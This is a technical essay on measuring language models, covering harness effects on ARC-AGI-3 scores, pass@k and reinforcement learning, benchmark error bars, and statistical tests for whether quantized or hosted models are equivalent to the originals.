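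In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What carries over between calls | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning state, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

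With the same model and games, changing the harness added 37 points and cut the cost by about a quarter. The harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

This happens because the input x changes. After the first call, the two harnesses give the model different text and stored state, so its next action comes from a different distribution. These differences accumulate over a long game. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may have to work out the same rule again, which would also explain the extra cost.

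*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already reported the effect of letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, then gave the score as 99.9%.

The Standard harness treats every provider's model alike, so Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' Standard scores. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a developer can achieve with Astra using OpenAI's own tools. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW reports that the most widely repeated comparison, which it had published itself, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra still leads Sol by a very large margin when both use the Standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%.

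Benchmark reports should also state whether the model could use tools. In *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI reported that o4-mini, when able to run Python code, scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one sample and 100% with a vote over eight samples. OpenAI labelled both scores and warned readers not to compare them with scores from models without tools.

### Does reinforcement learning add new answers?

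Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model samples transcripts for problems with known answers, a program checks the answers, and training makes transcripts with correct answers more probable. Some researchers argue that this only concentrates probability on answers the base model (the model before this training) could already give. Most of their evidence comes from pass@k scores.

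For example, on a hypothetical benchmark of ten questions, the base model answers each question correctly with probability 0.05. After training, the probability is 0.9 on seven questions and 0 on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 70%, while the base model's pass@k overtakes it at k = 24 and approaches 100% as k grows.

Shao and colleagues had noticed signs of this in 2024 while developing GRPO, now a standard algorithm for this kind of training. It became a major dispute in 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models led at small k but that base models overtook them at large k. They also found, according to Karan and Du, that the trained models' chains were concentrated among those to which the base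 model already gave high probability. Karan and Du cite two other 2025 studies, by He and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, that found base models ahead at large k.

Karan and Du's experiments support part of the claim. GRPO raised the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 78.5%. The base model reached 69.0% when sampled at a low temperature, so lowering the temperature alone accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent gain from training. The GRPO model's pass@k levelled off at large k, while power sampling's pass@k eventually matched the base model's.

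A good objection to using pass@k in this way is that, with enough samples, a model can get credit for guessing. Random guesses on a four-option question include the correct option 99% of the time after 16 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 256 random guesses would still include the correct answer 23% of the time. A base model with more varied answers will benefit more from guessing. Defenders of reinforcement learning have proposed counting a sample only if its chain is sound and its answer is correct, and some report that trained models then stay ahead at large k. That result depends on a judge, usually another language model, that can recognise a sound chain.

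The claim is also hard to state precisely. Without truncation, a language model gives every possible string a probability above zero, so strictly speaking a base model can already produce any answer. Training that raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to 0.9 only redistributes probability. But the base model would have had less than a 0.03% chance of producing that answer in 256 samples, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new. The claim is therefore meaningful only for a specified number of samples, k.

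"Concentrating" can also mean either favouring the base model's most common answers or making a rare correct answer the most common one. A method that only favours common answers can't beat the modal ceiling, the accuracy of a vote over unlimited samples from the base model. Reinforcement learning can, because it uses known correct answers. Researchers could test whether it has by comparing the trained model's pass@1 with the base model's majority@k at large k. If the trained model scores higher, training has done more than sharpen the base model's answer distribution.

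As of 2026, the evidence shows that reinforcement learning improved single-sample accuracy in several small open models and reduced the variety of their answers, sometimes enough to lower pass@k. It doesn't show that longer or larger training runs have the same limit. OpenAI's 2024 charts show o1 improving steadily with more reinforcement learning, but they plot only pass@1, which could rise whether or not larger runs have this limit. In its 2026 post on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. It seems unlikely that the base model would have found a proof in any practical number of samples. But outsiders can't sample that base model, and a single success isn't enough to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the rest of the system.

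### Error bars

A benchmark score would change if the evaluator ran the model again on the same questions or if the benchmark used different questions of the same kind. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the first kind of variation.

For M questions with K independent samples each, the squared standard error of pass@1 is

(variance of p between questions) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (MK)

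where p is the probability of a correct answer on a given question. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the random runs. Suppose that p is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. The average score is 60%, the variance between questions is 0.09, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.15. These are the standard errors in percentage points:

| Questions | Samples per question | From runs | From questions | Both |
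|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

An evaluator who samples each of 30 questions 64 times has 1,920 transcripts but a larger overall error than one who asks 500 questions once each.

Across a benchmark, results on the same question are correlated even when the runs are independent, because two attempts at an easy question will probably both succeed. In the example, this correlation, ρ, is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Under the earlier correction for correlated runs, 64 samples of one question are worth only 2.6 samples of different questions. Bay and Yearick show that no number of samples of one question can be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.7, samples of different questions.

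The right error bar depends on the claim. For the claim that a model averages 60% on these 30 questions, only the variation between runs matters, and 0.9 points is correct after 64 samples. For a claim about competition mathematics in general, the error is 5.5 points. That figure assumes the 30 questions are a random sample of the field, but exam questions are not chosen at random.

When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out. Suppose a second model has a correct-answer probability of 0.95 on the easy half and 0.35 on the hard half, 5 points better on both. With 64 samples per question, the difference between the models' scores has a standard error of 7.8 points if the scores are treated as unrelated. Subtracting the scores question by question reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect the improvement. In practice,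 one model will be better on some questions and worse on others, and the error bar has to include the variation in those differences.

Small exams can distinguish between models only coarsely. If xAI used both papers of the 2025 AIME, there were 30 questions, and the gap between 93.3% and 86.6% is two questions.

### What a comparable report contains

For the imaginary model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a report could give pass@1 as 60%, with standard errors of 0.9 points across runs and 5.5 across questions. Pass@9 would be 98%. Majority@9 could be anywhere from 55% to 91%, depending on how far the wrong answers agree, so a reader can't work it out from the other two numbers. Besides the settings that define the answer distribution, a report that others can compare with their own needs:

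- The name of the score and the value of k, with a rule for breaking ties if it is a vote.
- The number of samples drawn per question, which may be larger than k.
- The answer counts for each question, including wrong and missing answers.
- The harness and its version, the tools available to the model, and what carries over between calls.
- The tokens used or the price paid for the whole procedure, including every sample in a vote.
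- Separate errors for runs and questions, and a question-by-question error for any difference between models.
- The same score, k and harness for every system in a comparison. If a competitor has published only pass@1, the comparison should use pass@1.

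## Testing whether two systems are equivalent

Developers often replace one system with another that should behave the same way. They may store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, switch to a faster inference engine, or buy access to an open-weight model from a cheaper provider. They then usually check that the benchmark scores are similar. People mean several different things when they call two systems equivalent, and similar scores support only the weakest of these claims.

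### Five claims of equivalence

From strongest to weakest, two systems may have the same:

1. next-token distribution after every text
2. distribution over transcripts for every question
3. answer distribution for every question
4. modal answer to every question
5. accuracy on a benchmark

When two systems receive the same prompts and use the same decoding settings and answer rule, equal next-token probabilities imply equal transcript probabilities, because a transcript's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. The final-answer distributions are then also equal, since the probability of each answer is the sum of the probabilities of the transcripts that end in it. The two systems therefore have the same most probable answer.

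The fourth claim implies the fifth only if the benchmark scores the most common answer over unlimited samples. Systems with the same modal answers can still have very different pass@1. Identical answer distributions do guarantee the same pass@1, majority@k and pass@k.

None of these implications holds in reverse. The first two examples below use the toy question, where chain 1 ends in A and chains 2 and 3 end in B.

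| Same | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Next-token distributions | Chain 1's first token has probability 0.4 in one system and 0.9 in the other, but with greedy decoding both always write chain 1 |
| Answer distribution | Transcripts | One system writes the chains with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the other with 0.4, 0.6 and 0 |
| Modal answer | Answer distributions | B has probability 0.51 in one system and 0.99 in the other |
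| Accuracy | Modal answers | Each system is right on half of the questions, but on opposite halves |

### From token differences to answer differences

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. For two systems answering the same question:

distance between answer distributions ≤ distance between transcript distributions ≤ expected sum of per-token distances

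The first inequality holds because every event about answers is also an event about transcripts. For example, "the answer is B" is the same event as "the transcript ends in B". The largest difference over transcript events therefore can't be smaller than the largest difference over answer events.

The second inequality comes from a coupling, which runs two random systems on shared randomness while each still follows its own distribution. For a single token, the best coupling makes the systems disagree as rarely as possible, with probability equal to the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. When both systems generate one token at a time, they have the same preceding text until they first disagree, so the chance that they split at the next token is the distance at that point. The chance that they ever split is therefore at most the sum of these distances, averaged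 over the transcripts that the first system writes.

In the table's second example, the per-token sum and the transcript distance are both 0.3, but the answer distance is 0. If the second system always wrote chain 1 instead, all three would be 0.6.

Two systems' pass@1 on a question can differ by at most the answer distance between them. Their modal answers can differ only if that distance is at least half the leading answer's margin over the runner-up, because moving probability from the leading answer to a rival narrows the margin by twice the amount moved.

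Average token agreement is much less informative. For example, suppose two pairs of systems write transcripts of 5,000 tokens. In the first pair, one system gives 1% probability at every position to a stray token, such as an extra space, that the other never writes. In the second pair, the systems differ at only one token, where the chain either continues to answer A or writes "Wait" and reaches answer B. One system writes "Wait" with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.55.

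| | 0.01 at every token | 0.1 at one token |
|---|---|---|
| Average token agreement | 0.99 | 0.99998 |
| Sum of per-token distances | 50 | 0.1 |
| Identical transcripts, best coupling | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 0.9 |
| Distance between answer distributions | 0, if the stray tokens have no effect | 0.1 |

In the first pair, the transcripts can match only if the second system never writes a stray token, which has probability 0.99^5000, but the answers may still be unaffected. In the second pair, the tokens agree almost perfectly, but the probability of A falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the modal answer changes.

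The near-zero chance of matching transcripts in the first pair depends on both the kind and the size of the difference between the systems. If the systems instead chose between two interchangeable words at every position, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.50 in one system and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other, the distance per token would still be 0.01. But the best coupling of whole transcripts would make them match about 48% of the time, because a typical transcript from one system would also be fairly typical of the other.

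When the sum is 50, the inequality gives no useful bound, because no distance can exceed 1. Average agreement would have to be at least 0.99999 to guarantee, on its own, that no answer's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points over 5,000 tokens.

### What quantization changes

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, in fewer bits. Open-weight models usually come in a 16-bit format, and 4-bit versions are common. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) distinguishes two standards for quantized models. A task-lossless model keeps its benchmark accuracy within the variation that random sampling already causes. In practice, this means recovering at least 99% of the original model's accuracy on average. A distribution-lossless model has next-token distributions that are practically indistinguishable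 from the original's.

They measure the second standard with the expected acceptance rate. At each position in a set of texts, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each of the most likely tokens and add these up, then average the sums over positions. Apart from the omitted rare tokens, this equals 1 minus the average total variation distance. A rate of 0.99, their usual threshold, means that under the best coupling the two models pick the same next token 99% of the time. For some models, they used a threshold as low as 0.985.

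Their method gives each layer of the model its own number of bits. These are the average bits per weight that it needed:

| Model | Task-lossless | Distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

Other methods can also produce models that are task-lossless but not distribution-lossless. Helcig and colleagues tested 4-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B from two strong quantization methods, QTIP and YAQA. These recovered 99.9% and 99.5% of the original accuracy, but their acceptance rates were only 0.954 and 0.962. Accuracy can even rank a less faithful version above a more faithful one. The distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B recovered 99.3% of the original accuracy, while the smaller task-lossless version recovered 100.3%.

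The distribution-lossless standard applies to next tokens, so meeting it doesn't establish whether answers change. Both pairs of systems in the 5,000-token example would pass the 0.99 threshold. Some indirect evidence suggests that the standard is strict enough in practice. On GSM8K, the distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B wrote chains of the same length as the original, while the task-lossless version used 2.2% more tokens and an ordinary 4-bit version used 2.9% more. Helcig and colleagues also fed 15 of the original model's responses through the distribution-lossless version. The two models' top choices matched at 98.1% of the 6,531 positions, and the mismatches were minor changes of wording or punctuation. But this test returns to the original text after each mismatch, so it can't show how the response would have continued from a different word.

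With more aggressive quantization, different words can lead a long way. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave these results on MATH-500:

| Version | Accuracy | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
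| 3-bit, GPTQ method | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 3-bit, AWQ method | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

Four-bit weights largely preserved this model's accuracy, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model and the quantization method, as well as on the number of bits.

To locate the changes, Lotfi and colleagues gave the 16-bit and 3-bit AWQ models the same text and compared their next-token distributions at every position using the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The divergence was highest where the quantized model wrote words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at mathematical symbols and formatting. It also increased closely with the original model's uncertainty about the next token. We'd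 partly expect this, because rounding errors also change the output where the top tokens are nearly tied.

These words matter because the chain can branch at them. The 16-bit model made 72 errors on the 500 problems, and in 19 of them the chain reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. The AWQ version made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words during decoding, these errors fell by up to 58%. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had no consistent effect. The other errors also more than doubled, from 53 to 126, so branching doesn't explain the whole increase.

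Token-level changes don't always harm the reasoning. *RATIO* (2026) identifies tokens that become more probable under both AWQ and GPTQ, but warns that these shifts alone don't necessarily mean the reasoning has become less efficient. Token-level averages can also hide large differences in accuracy. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared two ways of compressing Gemma-3-4B by setting some weights to zero. The two compressed models had the same divergence from the original on GSM8K and changed the top token at nearly the same share of positions, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

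Felicio still finds total variation a better statistic to report than KL divergence. Across 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. When she compared copies across different models and texts, KL divergence gave the lower value to the copy with more changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. Total variation is therefore useful to anyone who needs exact token agreement, for example to reuse stored outputs. Felicio didn't study how changes accumulate once each model continues from its own text.

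The gap between two systems also depends on the decoding settings they share. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) measured the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B over four mathematics and science benchmarks at three temperatures.

| Temperature | 16-bit | 3-bit | 3-bit responses that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.1 | 10.2 | 97.6% |
| 0.6 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 83.7% |
| 1.0 | 75.5 | 38.3 | 48.6% |

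The gap is 64 points at the lowest temperature and 37 at the highest. Most of the 3-bit model's failures were endless repetition, which moved much of the probability in its answer distribution to "no answer". A higher temperature helps to break the repetition. Athmaram and colleagues also chose a temperature for the quantized model by matching its next-token probabilities to the original's. This raised its accuracy on MATH problems to 51%, from 34% under the settings that Qwen recommends for its quantized models. Equivalence at the same settings is therefore a different claim from equivalence when each system has suitable settings, and a developer who can change the settings may care more about the second.

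### Comparing systems question by question

Dutta and colleagues found that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while many answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right (reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions*, 2026). Counting flips in both directions is better than comparing average accuracy, but the count needs a baseline if the systems sample their answers.

Two runs of one model also disagree. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two runs is right is 2p(1 − p). For the imaginary model in the section on benchmark scores, which has p = 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, this chance averages 30%. On a 500-question benchmark, about 150 answers would flip between two runs of the unmodified model, so only flips beyond that number are evidence of a change.

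Helcig and colleagues mention a related proposal by Kübler and colleagues (2026), who apply McNemar's test to the outcomes on individual questions. This tests whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. It is sensitive to a loss of accuracy, but it detects no difference if 50 answers improve and 50 get worse.

A direct test of the third claim would sample both systems many times on each question and compare the two answer distributions. Studies of reasoning models that do this are hard to find. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) comes close for two models that choose among listed options. It takes 200 records from each of 12 tasks and reports, for each pair of configurations, the average total variation distance between the option probabilities and how often the top option changes (the flip rate). It compares the effects of 8-bit and 4-bit weights with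 those of restarting the server or changing the engine, which are the right baseline for deciding whether quantization matters. The choice of records also affects the results, since weighting the tasks equally instead of by size raised the quantized models' flip rates by 26% to 36%.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) shows that large changes in transcripts can have little effect on answers. It studies quantized reward models, which score candidate responses so that a system can return the highest-scoring one. On mathematics problems with up to 64 candidates, the quantized and original reward models often selected different responses, but usually with the same final answer. The answers differed about three times as often on MATH-500 as on GSM8K, so results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

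Estimates of the answer distance from samples tend to be too high. If two identical systems each give one of two answers with equal probability, their observed frequencies will differ by about 0.07 on average after 64 runs of each. If the answers are long programs that rarely match as strings, the observed distance between two identical systems may be close to 1. A simple check is to split one system's runs into two halves and measure the distance between them. The distance between the two systems is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the distance between the halves, with both computed from the same number of runs per side.

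### Auditing a hosted model

Customers of a hosted service often can't inspect the model behind it. Providers may quantize a model without announcing it, or make mistakes in serving it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference implementation. Several groups have developed tests for such differences that use the returned text.

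In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of completions from the service with a sample from a trusted copy. They choose a measure of similarity between two completions, such as the number of positions where the tokens match. For each prompt they take the average similarity within the first sample, add the average similarity within the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between the samples. The expected result is 0 if the two distributions are the same. To test whether an observed value is too large to be chance, they can shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and recalculate the value each time.

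They tested this on completions of up to 50 tokens, with 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt. The median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking. They then applied the test to 31 commercial services for Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

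The measure of similarity determines which claim of equivalence the test examines. If two completions count as similar only when their final answers match, the expected result for one question is

Σ (m₁(a | x) − m₂(a | x))², summed over all answers a

where m₁ and m₂ are the two answer distributions. This turns the procedure into a test of the third claim. For the toy systems with chain probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, 0.6, 0, the result is 0. If whole transcripts have to match, it is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A coarser measure can miss real differences, as Gao and colleagues point out for the case where the test records only whether each answer is correct.

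In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need only one response from the service per prompt. They generate many responses to the same prompt with a trusted local copy of the model. They then score every response, including the service's, based on how highly the local model ranks each of the response's tokens among all possible next tokens, and find where the service's score falls among the local scores. If the models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its positions over many prompts should be spread evenly.

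A likelihood-tail test looks for individual responses that are too improbable under the model a provider claims to use. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It runs each returned text through the claimed model and measures how improbable the tokens are compared with the model's own samples. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, since an honest provider may use unusual settings. It then counts the responses whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

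The strictest approach reproduces the random draws. Karvonen and colleagues assume the provider and the auditor share a random seed. The auditor feeds the returned tokens into a trusted copy of the model and checks at each position whether the same random numbers would have produced the same token. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. This test can detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

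Many services hide the reasoning chain, and some of these tests then stop working.

| Test | What the auditor needs from the service | If the chain is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Several responses per prompt | Works on the final answers |
| Rank-based test | One response per prompt, with every token | The published score fails, though a score of the visible answer could replace it |
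| Likelihood-tail test | One response per prompt, with every token | Fails as designed |
| Shared-seed test | Every token and the seed | Fails |
| Random-string probes | Short visible strings | Works, but tests something else |

An auditor who scores the answer without the reasoning chain is using the direct-answer distribution, so an honest response can look very surprising. The summaries of the chain that some services provide don't help, because the model didn't continue from them. *API-TAIL* switched reasoning off in its controlled experiments.

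The rank-based test can be repaired in principle. Zhu and colleagues allow the score to be any function of the prompt and response, so an auditor could remove the chains from the local responses too and score only the final answers. The positions would still be evenly spread for an honest service, but the test would probably be weaker, since a short final answer contains much less information than a long chain.

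Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid the problem by asking the service for random numbers or short random strings. Models have characteristic biases on these tasks, so the visible responses can serve as a fingerprint. In an audit of live services, this method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. But it can't show whether the answers to a customer's own questions have changed. Zhang and colleagues also don't treat changes in reasoning effort as something to detect, although these can greatly alter an answer distribution.

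Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model. A customer can still use the two-sample test to compare the service's current final answers with its earlier ones, or with another provider's.

### How many runs a difference takes

Suppose one system gives an answer with probability p and another gives it with probability q. To detect the difference on a single question at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, each system needs about

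n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent runs. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| Probabilities | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 385 |
| 0.5 and 0.55 | about 1,560 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | about 39,000 |

Partial substitution is hard to detect from answers alone. If a model gives a particular answer half the time and the provider sends 10% of requests to another model that always gives that answer, its probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.55.

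Spreading the runs over many questions is a more efficient way to find out whether anything has changed. Suppose the probability of a correct answer starts at 0.5 on each of 500 questions, then rises by 0.1 on half of them and falls by 0.1 on the other half. The average accuracy stays at 50%, so comparing benchmark scores would not reveal the change. But a two-sample test statistic, computed on correctness for each question and then averaged over the questions, would detect it about 90% of the time with 10 runs per question, or 5,000 runs per system. The test wouldn't identify which questions had moved in which direction.

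### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

With 64 runs per system on one question, a test has only about a 21% chance of detecting a change in an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The test would usually find no significant difference whether the systems were identical or differed by those 10 points, so this result can't be evidence that they are equivalent. A less careful evaluator who used fewer runs would be even more likely to get it.

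*MatGPTQ* (2026) quantizes each model three times with different calibration data and marks a score as "indistinguishable" from full precision when a 95% interval for the difference includes zero. If the three scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the full-precision score is fixed, that interval extends about 5 points in each direction. A model that scores 4 points worse could therefore be marked "indistinguishable".

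Very large samples create the opposite problem. No practical replacement is identical to the original, so a powerful enough test will reject it over a trivial difference. Gao and colleagues found that their test could usually detect 42 steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate. With enough samples, even differences in numerical rounding could become statistically significant, although they would not matter to someone choosing a provider.

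Both problems go away if the evaluator states a tolerance in advance and treats the systems as different until the data show otherwise. The tolerance is the largest difference acceptable for the intended use. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. This gives at most a 5% chance of declaring two systems equivalent when their true difference is at or beyond the tolerance. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, because it rules out a difference that is too large in either direction.

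A small sample now counts against the claim instead of in its favour. If both systems gave an answer in exactly half of 64 runs, the interval would extend 14.5 points either way, so the evaluator could claim equivalence only to within about 15 points. When the true probabilities are both 0.5, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes this many runs:

| Tolerance | Runs per system |
|---|---|
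| 10 points | 429 |
| 5 points | 1,713 |
| 1 point | about 43,000 |

Task-lossless quantization has an explicit tolerance: the quantized model must recover at least 99% of the original model's accuracy. But Helcig and colleagues apply this threshold to the average of three runs, so a model whose true recovery is slightly below 99% could pass by chance. An equivalence test would require the lower end of the confidence interval for recovery to be above 99%.

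Some audits state their tolerance as a set of acceptable configurations. *API-TAIL* sets its threshold using 16 to 19 versions of the claimed model that differ in temperature, repetition penalty, default prompt and precision. Without the versions that use repetition penalties, the test would have wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. With the full set, it flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 7% of the time.

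Passing a test with this kind of tolerance doesn't prove that two systems are equivalent. When *API-TAIL* applied the same set of acceptable versions to adapted forms of the two-sample and rank-based tests, neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Its own test did much better, with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, power never exceeded 0.07, even when a quarter of the responses came from the substitute. A pass in that setting would be almost no evidence of which model the service was running. The acceptable versions may also differ from one another in their answers, because the procedure doesn't limit how far a penalty or a default prompt can shift an answer distribution.

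The tolerance should depend on how the answers will be used. If each answer is used on its own, the tolerance could be a limit on the change in pass@1. If the system votes, both systems have the same modal answer as long as the distance between their answer distributions is less than half the margin. For a margin of 0.2, showing that the distance is below 0.1 is enough, which takes several hundred runs per system when only two answers are plausible. For a margin of 0.02, it takes about 43,000 runs per system. That is too many to run for every question on a benchmark, so it makes more sense to list the near-ties separately than to claim that the two systems give the same modal answer to every question.

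## Finding where in a chain the answer is settled

The final-answer distribution gives the probability of each answer before the model has written any reasoning. The same kind of distribution can be estimated after each sentence of a chain, and tracking how it changes shows where the answer is settled. Researchers keep the first t sentences of a chain, generate the rest many times, and record how often each answer comes up. They then add the next sentence of the original chain and repeat. Let p_t(a) be the probability of answer a after t sentences. At t = 0, this is the ordinary final-answer distribution, and after the last sentence, it is the probability of a given the complete chain.

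"Settled" needs a definition, because an answer's probability can rise and then fall again. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a chain committed from the first position after which one answer's probability stays at or above a threshold, such as 0.8, until the end. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stop analyzing a chain once more than 98% of continuations give the same answer. The answer can still change after either threshold is reached, since at a probability of 0.8 one continuation in five gives a different answer.

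### The averaging identity

Every continuation after sentence t begins with some next sentence. Grouping the continuations by that sentence gives

p_t(a) = Σ_s p(s) · p_{t+1}(a, if the next sentence is s)

where the sum covers every sentence s that the model could write next, and p(s) is the probability that it writes s. For example, suppose the model can continue in three ways:

| Next sentence | Probability | Probability of B afterwards |
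|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Picks a wrong formula | 0.3 | 0 |
| Restates the question | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so B's probability before the sentence must also be 0.6. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

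The identity requires each continuation to use the same decoding settings as the original chain and to stay within what remains of that chain's token budget. If every continuation gets a fresh budget, those that start late in the chain may finish where the original run would have hit the limit.

B's probability therefore can't drift upwards on average across ordinary sampled chains, and if it appears to, there is an error in the setup. It does drift upwards across chains chosen because they ended in B. In the example, those chains mostly continue with the right equation, and B's average probability after the next sentence is 0.87, compared with about 0.2 for chains that ended in another answer. A rising curve is thus expected in a study that selects its chains by their answers.

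The identity also implies that the squared changes in B's probability along a chain sum to at most p₀(1 − p₀), averaged over many chains. With p₀ = 0.5 and 144 sentences, the average chain length in *Thought Anchors*, evenly spread changes would be at most about 4 percentage points per sentence. The difference between two estimates from 100 continuations each has a standard error of about 7 points, so most single-sentence changes would be too small to detect. With p₀ = 0.02, evenly spread changes would be at most just over 1 point. This is why studies of this kind select questions on which the model's answers vary.

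### Forcing an answer early

Cutting the chain short and making the model answer immediately takes less compute than resampling. *STEP* (2026) appends "Final Answer:" to the unfinished chain, reads the probabilities of the candidate answers in a single pass, and rescales them to sum to 1. This measures what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point, whereas resampling measures which answers it would likely reach if it kept reasoning.

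Forced answers don't have to satisfy the identity. At the start of the chain they give the direct-answer distribution, which in the toy question could be 0.9 for A. By the end of the chains, the average probability of A must be 0.4. With forced answers, A's average probability could therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.4, even though with resampling it stays at 0.4 on average throughout.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same chains. They took 10 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and picked one correct and one incorrect chain for each. At every sentence they collected 100 forced answers and 100 full continuations. Forced answers changed most at calculations, while plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, scored higher under resampling. A second reasoning model showed a similar pattern.

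The identity helps explain the difference. If the model is certain to write a particular calculation next, writing it can't change the resampled distribution, however necessary the calculation is, because the continuations sampled from the previous sentence already contained it. A forced answer may still change sharply at that point because the model now has the result in its context.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. Counting four for every digit gives 20, and the model started towards that answer in the chain they studied. The resampled accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers didn't show this rise because the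 model hadn't yet done the conversion.

Forced answers are the right measure for deciding when to stop the model early to save tokens, and resampling is the right method for finding which step decided the outcome.

### Forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They started from one response by GPT-3.5 and, at each position, considered every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations after each alternative and weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities, as in the averaging identity. Because they left out the rarer tokens, the identity holds only approximately.

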